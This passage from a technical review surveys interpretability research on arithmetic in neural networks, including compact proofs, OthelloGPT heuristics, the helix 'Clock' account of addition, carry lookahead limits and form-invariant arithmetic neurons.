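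These networks have a single attention head, which copies the numbers it attends to into the output. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so it mostly copies the largest. Gross and colleagues used this structure to prove that it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the one in last place and one other. If the network is right on every such list that can be made from a more varied list while keeping its largest and last numbers, it is also right on the more varied list. They call this the *cubic* proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of how many different numbers can appear.

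The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations instead of 2⁴⁷, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. Shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations, such as treating attention as depending only on how large a number is. The best of these takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees 70.2%. Another of about the same length simplifies more of the network and guarantees 28.3%.

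The networks still handle the remaining inputs correctly. The guarantee drops because a simplified description leaves small discrepancies, and the proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues name this as the main obstacle. When they approximated each of the four matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the individual errors were small but the guarantee became worthless. The guaranteed error is therefore only an upper limit, and someone might still find a proof that is both shorter and tighter. Among certain proofs of similar length, the guarantee was also higher for networks whose attention fitted the simple description more closely.

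Gross and colleagues also count the *unexplained dimensions* of each proof, which are the values an investigator still has to read off the network after assuming the structure that the proof relies on. Brute force on lists of four leaves 2³⁰ of them, a full lookup table with one value for each of 64 possible answers on each of 2²⁴ inputs. The next table shows how the count grows as the lists get longer or the range of numbers gets wider.

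| Length of list | Range of numbers | Unexplained dimensions, brute force | Unexplained dimensions, cubic | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic | Accuracy guaranteed by cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0–63 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁴ | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 0–63 | 2³⁶ | 2¹⁴ | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 0–63 | 2⁶⁶ | 2¹⁴ | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 0–63 | 2¹²⁶ | 2¹⁴ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
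| 10 | 0–127 | 2⁷⁷ | 2¹⁶ | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% |

Each extra number in the list multiplies the size of the lookup table by 64, but the cubic description stays at about 2¹⁴ values. For lists of twenty numbers, the cubic proof ran in under two minutes, while brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. A table of sums and column addition differ in the same way, but here the difference was measured on real networks.

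In the last row, however, doubling the range of numbers roughly quadruples the length of the cubic description, because that description still contains tables with an entry for each pair of numbers. On this account, the mechanism is general as the list gets longer but closer to a table as the numbers get larger. Part of this growth may reflect a gap in the explanation, since Gross and colleagues could not find a much shorter way to verify the copying step. They also trained separate networks for each setting, so the figures show how a type of mechanism scales across networks. They do not propose proof length as a measure of generality, which is a further inference from their results.

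### Later work on compact proofs

Two follow-up studies applied the method to harder tasks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined a network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59, which it did correctly for all 3,481 pairs. Earlier researchers had described its layer of 512 neurons by listing what the layer does on every input. Yip and colleagues call this a null interpretation because it gives no understanding of how the layer works. They found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. From this they derived an upper limit on the layer's relative error without running every input. Any limit below 1 is informative, but theirs was loose. It was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the part of the calculation, while the true error was 0.03 to 0.05.

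Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects, and all 100 were perfectly accurate. A proof based on one explanation of their mechanism ran about three times faster than brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks in that half departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. A known short description can therefore fit one network but not another with identical outputs.

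A rival explanation from earlier research gave a useless guarantee for all 100 networks. That research had supported the explanation with causal interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true. They add that interventions don't measure how simple an explanation is. Failing to prove a useful guarantee is also weak evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be partly correct and the proof wasteful.

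*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging work in mechanistic interpretability, measures an explanation's accuracy by how tight the guarantee is and its simplicity by how short the proof is. The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues, offers a less strict alternative in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). This method adds the surprise contained in an explanation to the surprise that remains once we accept it, and counts the explanation with the lowest total as the best. It resembles minimum description length and also depends on a choice of language.

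*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to scale up by generating proofs automatically with a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the activity of many layers as one shared set of features. A proof could check features one at a time if each acted alone, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially if they interact. In a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total. Training the crosscoder to concentrate activity raised this to 80% but made the crosscoder's reconstruction of the model's activity about 20% worse. The paper obtains informative bounds for individual layers but not yet for a whole model.

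Even a very small network can be hard to explain fully, although its short list of weights is a complete description of it. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on algorithmic tasks and released as test cases for interpretability. According to *AlgZoo*, the field isn't close to fully understanding these networks.

### OthelloGPT and its finite board

Othello is a game on an 8 × 8 board in which players capture lines of each other's pieces. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million weights, trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. It first computes who holds each square and then where the player may move, though the two stages overlap. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong, examined both stages.

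The rule for legal moves in Othello fits in one sentence: a player may move to an empty square if a straight line of the opponent's pieces starts next to it and ends at one of the player's own. The report lists the 1,036 arrangements that satisfy this rule, 15 to 18 for each square. It then looks for neurons that detect these patterns by comparing neuron activity with 60,000 board positions. The match is scored by F1, which reaches 1 only if a neuron responds to every occurrence of its patterns and to nothing else. In three of the eight layers alone, neurons devoted to a single move matched 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99. With all neurons included and a threshold of 0.9, the figure was 90.6%.

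The first stage also seems to rely on local rules. One such rule is that if a player moves to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The report tentatively concludes that the whole network is a bag of independent heuristics, but its evidence does not rule out a succinct algorithm alongside them.

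A bag of rules can cover this game because the board is finite. From any square, each direction allows one pattern for every possible length of the captured line. Adding these up for a board with N squares on each side gives

(N − 1)(N − 2)(10N − 6) / 3 patterns,

which is 1,036 when N is 8. On a 16 × 16 board there would be 10,780. A table of positions would be hopeless by comparison, since there are up to 3 × 10³⁰ ways to leave each square of the ordinary board empty or occupied by either player, and about 10¹²² on the larger board. The one-sentence rule stays the same on both. In its growth, then, the list of patterns lies between a table and the general rule, but on the ordinary board it is short enough for a network of this size to store in full. If every pattern had a perfect detector and the network always knew who held each square, it would never make an illegal move, however local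 its rules.

Earlier researchers found that the network's top prediction is illegal about 0.01% of the time. The report suggests that these errors may come from rare positions that the heuristics handle badly, but it did not examine them. One reader commented that training might favour rules over the obvious algorithm of updating the board move by move, because that algorithm can take 60 sequential steps and the network has only eight layers.

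### Short descriptions that a network may not use

Another comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* questions whether such a list differs from an algorithm. A fixed circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so complexity theorists treat a series of circuits as one algorithm if a single finite procedure can generate the circuit for every size. The legal-move patterns meet this condition because the one-sentence rule generates the list for a board of any size. A program that applies the rule would also carry out a long series of local checks, so OthelloGPT may be running the general rule with all its checks in parallel.

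This defence would also turn the full table of sums into an algorithm, since "store the sum of each pair" generates a table of any size. The fact that a short description generates the right list doesn't show that anything in the network plays the role of that description. An investigator can test for this by ablating one component and checking which sums change. Removing an entry from a table affects one sum, but removing a column adder's case for 7 + 8 affects every sum that adds those digits in any column.

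By this test, OthelloGPT's legal-move stage looks more like a list. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its own move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. A component that applied the general rule to the whole board should affect many squares at once. But the effect on the neuron's own move is small, which may mean that other neurons have the same function. The test also provides little evidence about the stage that computes which player holds each square.

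A column adder with a separate copy of its 200 cases for each column would give an intermediate result. Damaging the case for 7 + 8 in the tens column would affect every sum with those digits in the tens, but no sum that has them only in the hundreds. Each extra digit would add 200 cases to such a network, but would multiply the number of entries in a full table by 100.

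## What studies of addition in language models found

Researchers have also studied addition in pretrained language models with billions of weights, using probes, ablations and swaps of internal states instead of proofs. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Depending on the study, a model adds by combining many small rules, by rotating numbers like the hands of a clock, by working out the sum's rough size and last digit along separate paths, or by guessing each carry from only the neighbouring column. The studies also differ in their models, numbers and prompts, and in how much error they allow.

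The models came out between 2021 and 2024. None is a current frontier model, so these findings do not show how the newest systems add.

### Finding the components that matter

Nikankin and colleagues used *activation patching* to find the parts of a model that matter for arithmetic. They ran the model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". An interchange intervention makes the same kind of swap to test what a proposed algorithm predicts, but patching needs no proposed algorithm because it only measures how much the component matters.

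Let r be the correct answer to the original prompt and r′ the correct answer to the other one. If P gives the model's probabilities before the swap and P* those after it, the effect is

E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ].

For example, suppose a swap lowers the probability of r from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises that of r′ from 0.01 to 0.03. The two fractions are 2 and 1, so the effect is their average, 1.5.

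In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition. The model also uses three of them for the other operators. One copies the first number to the position of the "=" sign, another copies the operator, and another copies the second number. The multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) in the second half of the model then process the copied information there. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the "=" position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

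The circuit's faithfulness of 0.96 is based on logits, not on the share of answers it gets right. A circuit could reach that score while getting every answer wrong, if the correct answer's logit were always 98% of the highest logit.

An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, each a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. Nikankin and colleagues kept the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. Faithfulness stayed high, which left 3,200 neurons per operator to explain.

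### Rules for ranges, remainders and digits

Nikankin and colleagues described each of these neurons by the prompts that activate it and the answers it makes more likely. They found the prompts by plotting the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. They found the answers with the *logit lens*, which shows how a neuron's fixed vector would change the score of each possible token.

Many neurons had recognizable patterns. In Llama3-8B, one neuron in layer 31 responds to sums around 250 and raises the scores of answers from 250 to 259. Another in the same layer raises the scores of numbers with a 6 in the tens place, such as 164 and 363. A neuron in layer 17 responds when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. One in layer 16 responds to small numbers but raises the scores of answers with no obvious connection to them, such as 922 and 169. Nikankin and colleagues suggest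 that neurons like this last one prepare information for later layers.

They matched neurons to rules automatically. For a rule that covers k prompts, the method takes the k prompts on which a neuron is strongest and counts a match if the rule covers at least 60% of them. For neurons that directly promote answers, the ranking of prompts also takes into account how much the neuron's vector favours the correct answer. A neuron can match several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one.

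The threshold of 0.6 is much stricter for narrow rules than for wide ones. With numbers from 0 to 300, about 6% of additions have a sum from 150 to 180, so a neuron responding at random would overlap with that rule by about 6%. The rule "the first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so a random neuron would overlap with it by 50%. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand. The 91% may therefore include neurons that follow their rules closely and others that follow them only loosely.

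### Removing one rule at a time

A neuron can respond to a pattern without affecting the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues also ran ablations. For each rule, they collected 100 prompts to which it applied and 100 to which it did not, all of which the model had answered correctly. They then set every neuron matched to the rule to zero. Average accuracy fell by 29 points from 95% on the prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on the others.

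Most answers stayed correct. Nikankin and colleagues explain that some neurons do not respond to many of the prompts their rule should cover, and that several rules support each answer, so the others can make up for a missing one.

A second ablation supports the explanation that the rules back each other up. Nikankin and colleagues listed the rules that should apply to a given prompt, then removed the best-matching neurons for all of those rules at once. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons for the applicable rules from each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

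They repeated this test on copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training and got the same result each time. The rules appeared gradually. In the earlier copies, the rules that lasted until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of all the rules' combined contribution. They found no late, abrupt change like the one in grokking, but they would have missed any earlier one because their first copy came from step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model was already fairly good at arithmetic.

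### Numbers as positions on dials

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a single procedure instead of many rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, part of the internal state that represents a number repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and another part grows steadily with the number's size.

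They combined these parts, along with a period of 100, in a shape they call a generalized *helix*. For a number a, it has nine coordinates: a itself, and for each period T the pair

cos(2πa / T), sin(2πa / T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair is a position on a dial that makes a full turn every T numbers. When T is 10, for example, 36 and 46 are at the same point because they have the same last digit.

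Numbers in this form can be added by adding their angles, a procedure Kantamneni and Tegmark call the *Clock* algorithm. The table shows how it would work for 36 + 59.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
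| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The coordinate that grows with size separates 95 from 195. In principle, it could give the whole answer alone, but it would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. The fit was very close (R² = 0.997), but for sums below 100, adding positions along the line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The dials may therefore protect the model from small errors, because neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the dial with a period of 10.

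### How well the helix replaces the real states

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on pairs of additions that differ only in the first number. They took the model's state for that number in the first addition, found the nearest point on the fitted helix, and inserted that point into the second addition. They measured how much this raised the logit of the first addition's answer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. They compared the result with inserting the actual state and with inserting a summary of it from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the nine directions in which the states vary most.

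The table gives the rise in GPT-J at the layer where each method worked best.

| Task | Actual state | Helix | PCA summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual state and did better than the PCA summary. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the shape isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. On three of the other tasks the PCA summary did better, which suggests the models' representations of numbers contain structure the helix leaves out. These scores measure a change in logits, so 86% doesn't mean the helix would give the right answer on 86% of additions.

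Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use these helices to build one for the sum, and MLPs from layer 19 onwards convert it into scores for possible answers. The model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly when the researchers kept only 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to their average values. When they replaced the input to the 4,587 neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

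### What the Clock account leaves open

The central step is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark have evidence that particular layers receive helices for a and b and produce one for a + b, but they don't know how. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) × cos(b) − sin(a) × sin(b),

but could not isolate this calculation. Other methods can also turn the angles of two numbers into the angle of their sum. Some small transformers, for example, do modular addition by a different procedure, called Pizza. The evidence for the Clock algorithm is therefore strongest for the form of its inputs and outputs, and weaker for the operation that connects them.

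The helix for the sum accounted for less of the effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified algorithm, partly because Nikankin and colleagues had found neurons in the closely related Llama3-8B with patterns unlike those in GPT-J. They also say the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that work together.

In GPT-J, the direction that tracks a number's size has a sharp break at 100, which implies that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. An explanation of how a model adds 36 + 59 may therefore not apply to 226 + 68.

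### Rough size and exact last digit

The Claude 3.5 finding that Beckmann and Queloz cite comes from an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers re-expressed the model's internal activity as *features*, patterns of activity that respond to recognizable kinds of input. They then drew a graph of how the features active on a single prompt influence one another and the answer.

The graph for 36 + 59 had two main paths. In one, features for approximate values led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which led to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths joined to give 95.

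Neither path has to be exact by itself. The rough path can be off by up to 4 without changing the answer, because any estimate from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5. If the estimate were 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be 10 too low.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, in either order, which covers 200 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. If the model had a feature like this for each of the 55 possible pairs of digits, together they would cover the last digit of every sum.

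The same feature was active in text that contained no written addition, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model could find the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using this addition. The feature was also active where the next entry in an astronomical table depended on adding 6 and 39 minutes.

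Claude can also use a sum without stating it. When given (4 + 5) × 3, it correctly answered 27. Features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9, but other features indicated that a multiplication was still to come.

These examples show that the model uses part of its addition mechanism on a much wider range of inputs than prompts such as "36 + 59 =", but they do not show how wide that range is. The researchers found the examples by looking at texts where the feature was active, which would miss texts that require the same sum but leave the feature inactive. They also do not know how Claude recognizes that a text requires addition. When they asked Claude how it had found 95, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school, although the graph showed the two parallel paths.

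### Carrying from left to right

Some models write an answer one digit at a time, from left to right, while carries move from right to left. The first digit of 147 + 255 = 402 is 4 only because the units carry 1 into the tens and the tens then carry 1 into the hundreds. A model that writes the 4 first must already have used the units digits.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested whether models do this. They trained linear probes to read each digit of the sum from a model's states as the model produced the first token of its answer. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write each digit as a separate token, while Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits as one token. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes identified the hundreds digit reliably and the tens digit less reliably. Their accuracy on the units digit was less than 24%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

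Baeumel and colleagues proposed that the models use only the next column to the right to predict a carry. For example, the models would carry into the hundreds if the tens digits add up to 10 or more, and not if they add up to 8 or less. If the tens digits add up to 9, the carry depends on the units, so the models would guess, with an even chance of being right. The short-carry adder also uses only one column, but it never carries when that column adds up to 9.

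The hypothesis makes different predictions for different kinds of sum, so Baeumel and colleagues tested five kinds with 100 three-digit additions each. The table shows how often the hundreds digit was right, and includes the short-carry adder for comparison.

| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units | Proposed rule | Short-carry adder | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
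| 8 or less | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 8 or less | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 9 | No | 50% | 100% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| 9 | Yes | 50% | 0% | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| 10 or more | Either | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma had trouble only when the tens digits added up to 9, as the hypothesis predicts. But they did clearly better than guessing on those sums, so some information about the units probably reaches the first digit, or the models get some of the sums right in another way. The short-carry adder fits the results less well, because the models made mistakes both with and without a carry from the units.

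#### How the choice of weights affects the prediction

Baeumel and colleagues used the rule to predict that models would get the first digit right in 97.4% of additions of two three-digit numbers. Two digits can add up to 19 values, from 0 to 18. The rule is always right for 18 of these sums and right half the time when the sum is 9, which gives 18.5/19. The measured accuracies were close. Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, while Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%.

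But this prediction wrongly treats all 19 values as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, and only one adds up to 18. With random digits, the rule would guess on 10% of additions and get half of those wrong, so its accuracy would be 95%. Three of the four measured scores are above that. The scores are close to 97.4% partly because two discrepancies offset each other. Sums of 9 are about twice as common as the calculation assumes, but the models handle them better than the rule does.

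#### More numbers and longer numbers

Adding more numbers makes carries harder to predict. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the units. A model that predicted this carry from the tens digits alone could not determine whether the sum, 901, begins with 8 or 9.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule's accuracy on the first digit falls from 97.4% with two numbers to 87.8% with four and 54.0% with eleven. With random digits, a simpler formula gives 95%, 85% and 55%. The formula is 1 − c/20, where c is the largest carry that their calculation allows, because the last digit of the column's total is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, and c of those ten digits leave the carry uncertain.

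Baeumel and colleagues tested the prediction on sums of two to eleven numbers, with 5,000 problems for each count. With one worked example in the prompt, Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as predicted. On sums of eight or more numbers, the models did somewhat worse than the rule predicted, which the researchers suspect may reflect a lack of such sums in the training data.

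Llama-3-8B made almost no mistakes on three-digit sums because it writes the entire answer as one token. To make it look ahead to a later token, Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers, which it splits into two tokens of three digits. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds digits add up to 9, so a carry from the tens causes a carry into the thousands. Llama-3-8B writes the thousands digit before it reaches the hundreds and tens, and its accuracy on that digit fell sharply for such sums. Its accuracy did not fall this way when the hundreds digits added up to 10 or more without a carry from the tens.

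The six-digit test contained no sums in which the hundreds digits added up to 9 and no carry came from the tens. It therefore can't show whether Llama-3-8B guesses when those digits add up to 9 or, like the short-carry adder, always leaves out the carry. Baeumel and colleagues also did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

### Where wrong answers come from

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the incorrectly answered prompts, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the errors. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the prompts the model got wrong, so weak support may explain the errors instead.

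This is weak evidence about the cause of the errors, because both the difference and the sample were small. It is also close to a restatement of what an error is, since a model answers wrongly whenever another answer scores higher than the correct one. The new information is that the matched neurons contribute to the correct answer's low score.

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J's errors. The model got 19.5% of the additions of numbers up to 99 wrong, and more than half of these wrong answers were numbers. Of these numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Counting answers within an error tolerance δ of 10 as correct would therefore raise the model's accuracy from 80.5% to at least 87%.

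GPT-J's answers were not significantly more likely to be 10 too low when the units digits produced a carry. They would have been if the model were dropping carries, as the no-carry adder does. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that GPT-J makes these errors when it turns the helix for the sum into scores for possible answers. The scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer often have the scores closest to its own. Smaller numbers also tend to get higher scores, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

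### The settings side by side

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B were tested in both the study of heuristics and the study of the Clock algorithm, and both were much less accurate in the first. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied heuristics, used numbers from 0 to 300 and prompts that contained only the sum. GPT-J answered 23% of these additions correctly, and Pythia-6.9B answered 30%. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who studied the Clock algorithm, used numbers up to 99 and added a short instruction after finding that the bare sum gave much worse results. In their tests, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, and Pythia-6.9B answered 77.2%.

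Both teams ran their main interventions only on prompts that the model had answered correctly. For GPT-J, the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found therefore describe less than a quarter of the additions in their range. The filter matters much less for Llama3-8B, which answered 97% of them correctly. Llama3-8B's tokenizer allows numbers up to 1,000, but most of the experiments used numbers up to 300. In such sums, the hundreds digits never add up to 10 or more, so these experiments do not test a carry out of that column.

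Differences in how models split numbers into tokens also limit the comparison. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that can write several digits as one token, and they note that a model with single-digit tokens might add differently. Mistral and Gemma use single-digit tokens, but Baeumel and colleagues tested what these models' internal states contain and which digits the models get wrong, without tracing individual neurons.

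| Study | Models | Numbers | Selection of prompts | Tolerance | Level of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Two numbers, mostly 0–300 | Bare sums that the model answers correctly | Exact answers; a neuron can miss up to 40% of the prompts its rule covers | Individual neurons and the rules they follow |
| *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Two numbers, 0–99 | Sums with a short instruction; for interventions, only those answered correctly | Exact answers; in GPT-J, the helix has 86% of the actual state's effect on logits | The shape of internal states and the layers that change them |
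| Study of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two numbers, 0–99, and sums implied by other text | Individual examples | No error rate for the account as a whole | Features and their influence on one another in a single prompt |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B | Two to eleven numbers, 100–899; pairs of six-digit numbers for Llama | Right and wrong answers | Exact digits; the proposed rule is wrong on half of the uncertain carries | A rule that links the digits of the input to those of the answer |

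## Whether a mechanism found on one set of inputs works on another

Each of these studies explains how a model adds numbers within a particular range and in particular prompts. A reader might also ask whether Llama3-8B's rules for bare sums solve word problems. Answering yes means using a mechanism found under one input distribution, D, to predict behaviour under another, D′. The reweighting bound does not help when D′ contains inputs that D leaves out.

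### Three outcomes under a changed distribution

Suppose an investigator studies an adding program on two-digit numbers, finds that it works column by column and carries correctly, and then gives it longer numbers. There are three possible outcomes:

- *The same mechanism still gives right answers.* This happens with the full-carry adder.
- *The same mechanism gives wrong answers.* This happens with the short-carry adder, for example on 457 + 346.
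- *Another mechanism takes over.* A program might add by columns up to 99 and look up longer sums in a table. Its answers are then as good as the table.

Both the old mechanism and a replacement can produce right or wrong answers on the new inputs, so accuracy doesn't show which one is in use. The difference matters because an investigator can use a description of the short-carry adder's mechanism to predict which longer sums it will get wrong, but only if that mechanism is still in use and hasn't been replaced by a table.

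*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of one mechanism taking over from another. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In training, every string either had properly nested brackets or had unequal numbers of opening and closing ones. A network could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested.

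Some networks accepted these strings, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected them, as the nesting rule requires. A small third group accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. These networks must have used a different rule on familiar strings, because this one wrongly accepts half of the unbalanced ones and would have limited their accuracy to 75%. All of them had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

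### The same sum in symbols, code and words

Experiments on the bag of heuristics used bare sums such as "226 + 68 =". In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether a model relies on the same neurons when the sum appears in Python code or a word problem. They used Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, which write every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. For each format and operator, they collected 200 prompts that the model answered correctly. They ranked neurons on half of these prompts and tested them on the other half. The figures below are for Llama-3-8B, and the smaller models showed the same trends.

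Starting at layer 19 of 32 in all three formats, a linear probe could read the answer at the last token of the prompt with more than 50% accuracy. Naganna and colleagues therefore focused on the MLP neurons at that position from layer 16 up. They ranked these neurons separately for each format, by how much patching each one changed the answer.

To compare the lists, they divided the number of neurons on all three by the number on at least one. This overlap was highest when each list held about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and then fell as the lists grew. A layer has about 14,000 neurons, so three random lists of 100 would have a neuron in common in only about one layer in 200. The most important neurons are therefore largely the same in every format, while those further down the lists are more specific to one. (If the lists went on growing, the overlap would have to rise again, because it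 is complete once every list contains every neuron.)

Two ablations tested whether the shared neurons matter:

- In the *keep-only* test, the researchers replaced all other MLP neurons from layer 16 up with their averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the intact model with about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. It rose more slowly for multiplication and division.
- In the *knockout* test, they replaced only the shared neurons. Faithfulness fell quickly, whereas removing equally many random neurons had little effect.

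Both tests left the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so the paper's claim that the shared neurons are "necessary and sufficient" applies only to the MLPs in the second half of the model. Faithfulness is again based on logits, not on the share of correct answers.

Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of 2,520 multiplications when they were written in code, but only 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. It therefore got at least 543 right in code and wrong in symbols. Naganna and colleagues took problems like these, recorded the shared neurons' activations at the last token of the successful run, and copied them into the failed run.

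Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions in symbols, whether the activations came from code or from words. For multiplication, it repaired 80–85%. For division, it repaired about 90% with activations from words, but results with activations from code varied more and got worse as more neurons were copied. Copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing. The researchers concluded that a model fails in one format mostly because a shared circuit is in the wrong activation state, not because the format uses a separate circuit.

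### What the repairs establish

Copying a value from a successful run into a failed one can repair the failure even if the two runs use different procedures. For example, a program might send sums in code to the full-carry adder and sums in symbols to the short-carry adder. Both adders write the digits of their answer to the same place, and a printer reads them from there. If an investigator copies those digits from a successful code run into a failed symbolic run of the same sum, the printer gives the right answer every time, even though the symbolic runs failed only because they used a different adder.

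The patch in the Llama models may also have carried the answer. It covered layers 16 to 31 at the position where the model produces its answer, and the answer is readable there from layer 19. Copying the shared neurons also largely means copying information about the sum. When the researchers matched these neurons to rules for addition in symbols, 1,813 of the 2,304 matches (79%) concerned the result, such as its range or its digits, and the rest concerned the numbers being added.

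Naganna and colleagues planned a control that could help show whether the patch supplies the answer. In this *mismatched* condition, the copied activations come from a problem with different numbers. But the paper reports repair rates only for matched and random patches, so the question remains open. The random patches show that not just any disturbance repairs the answer, but they can't settle the question because random neurons would carry little information about the sum.

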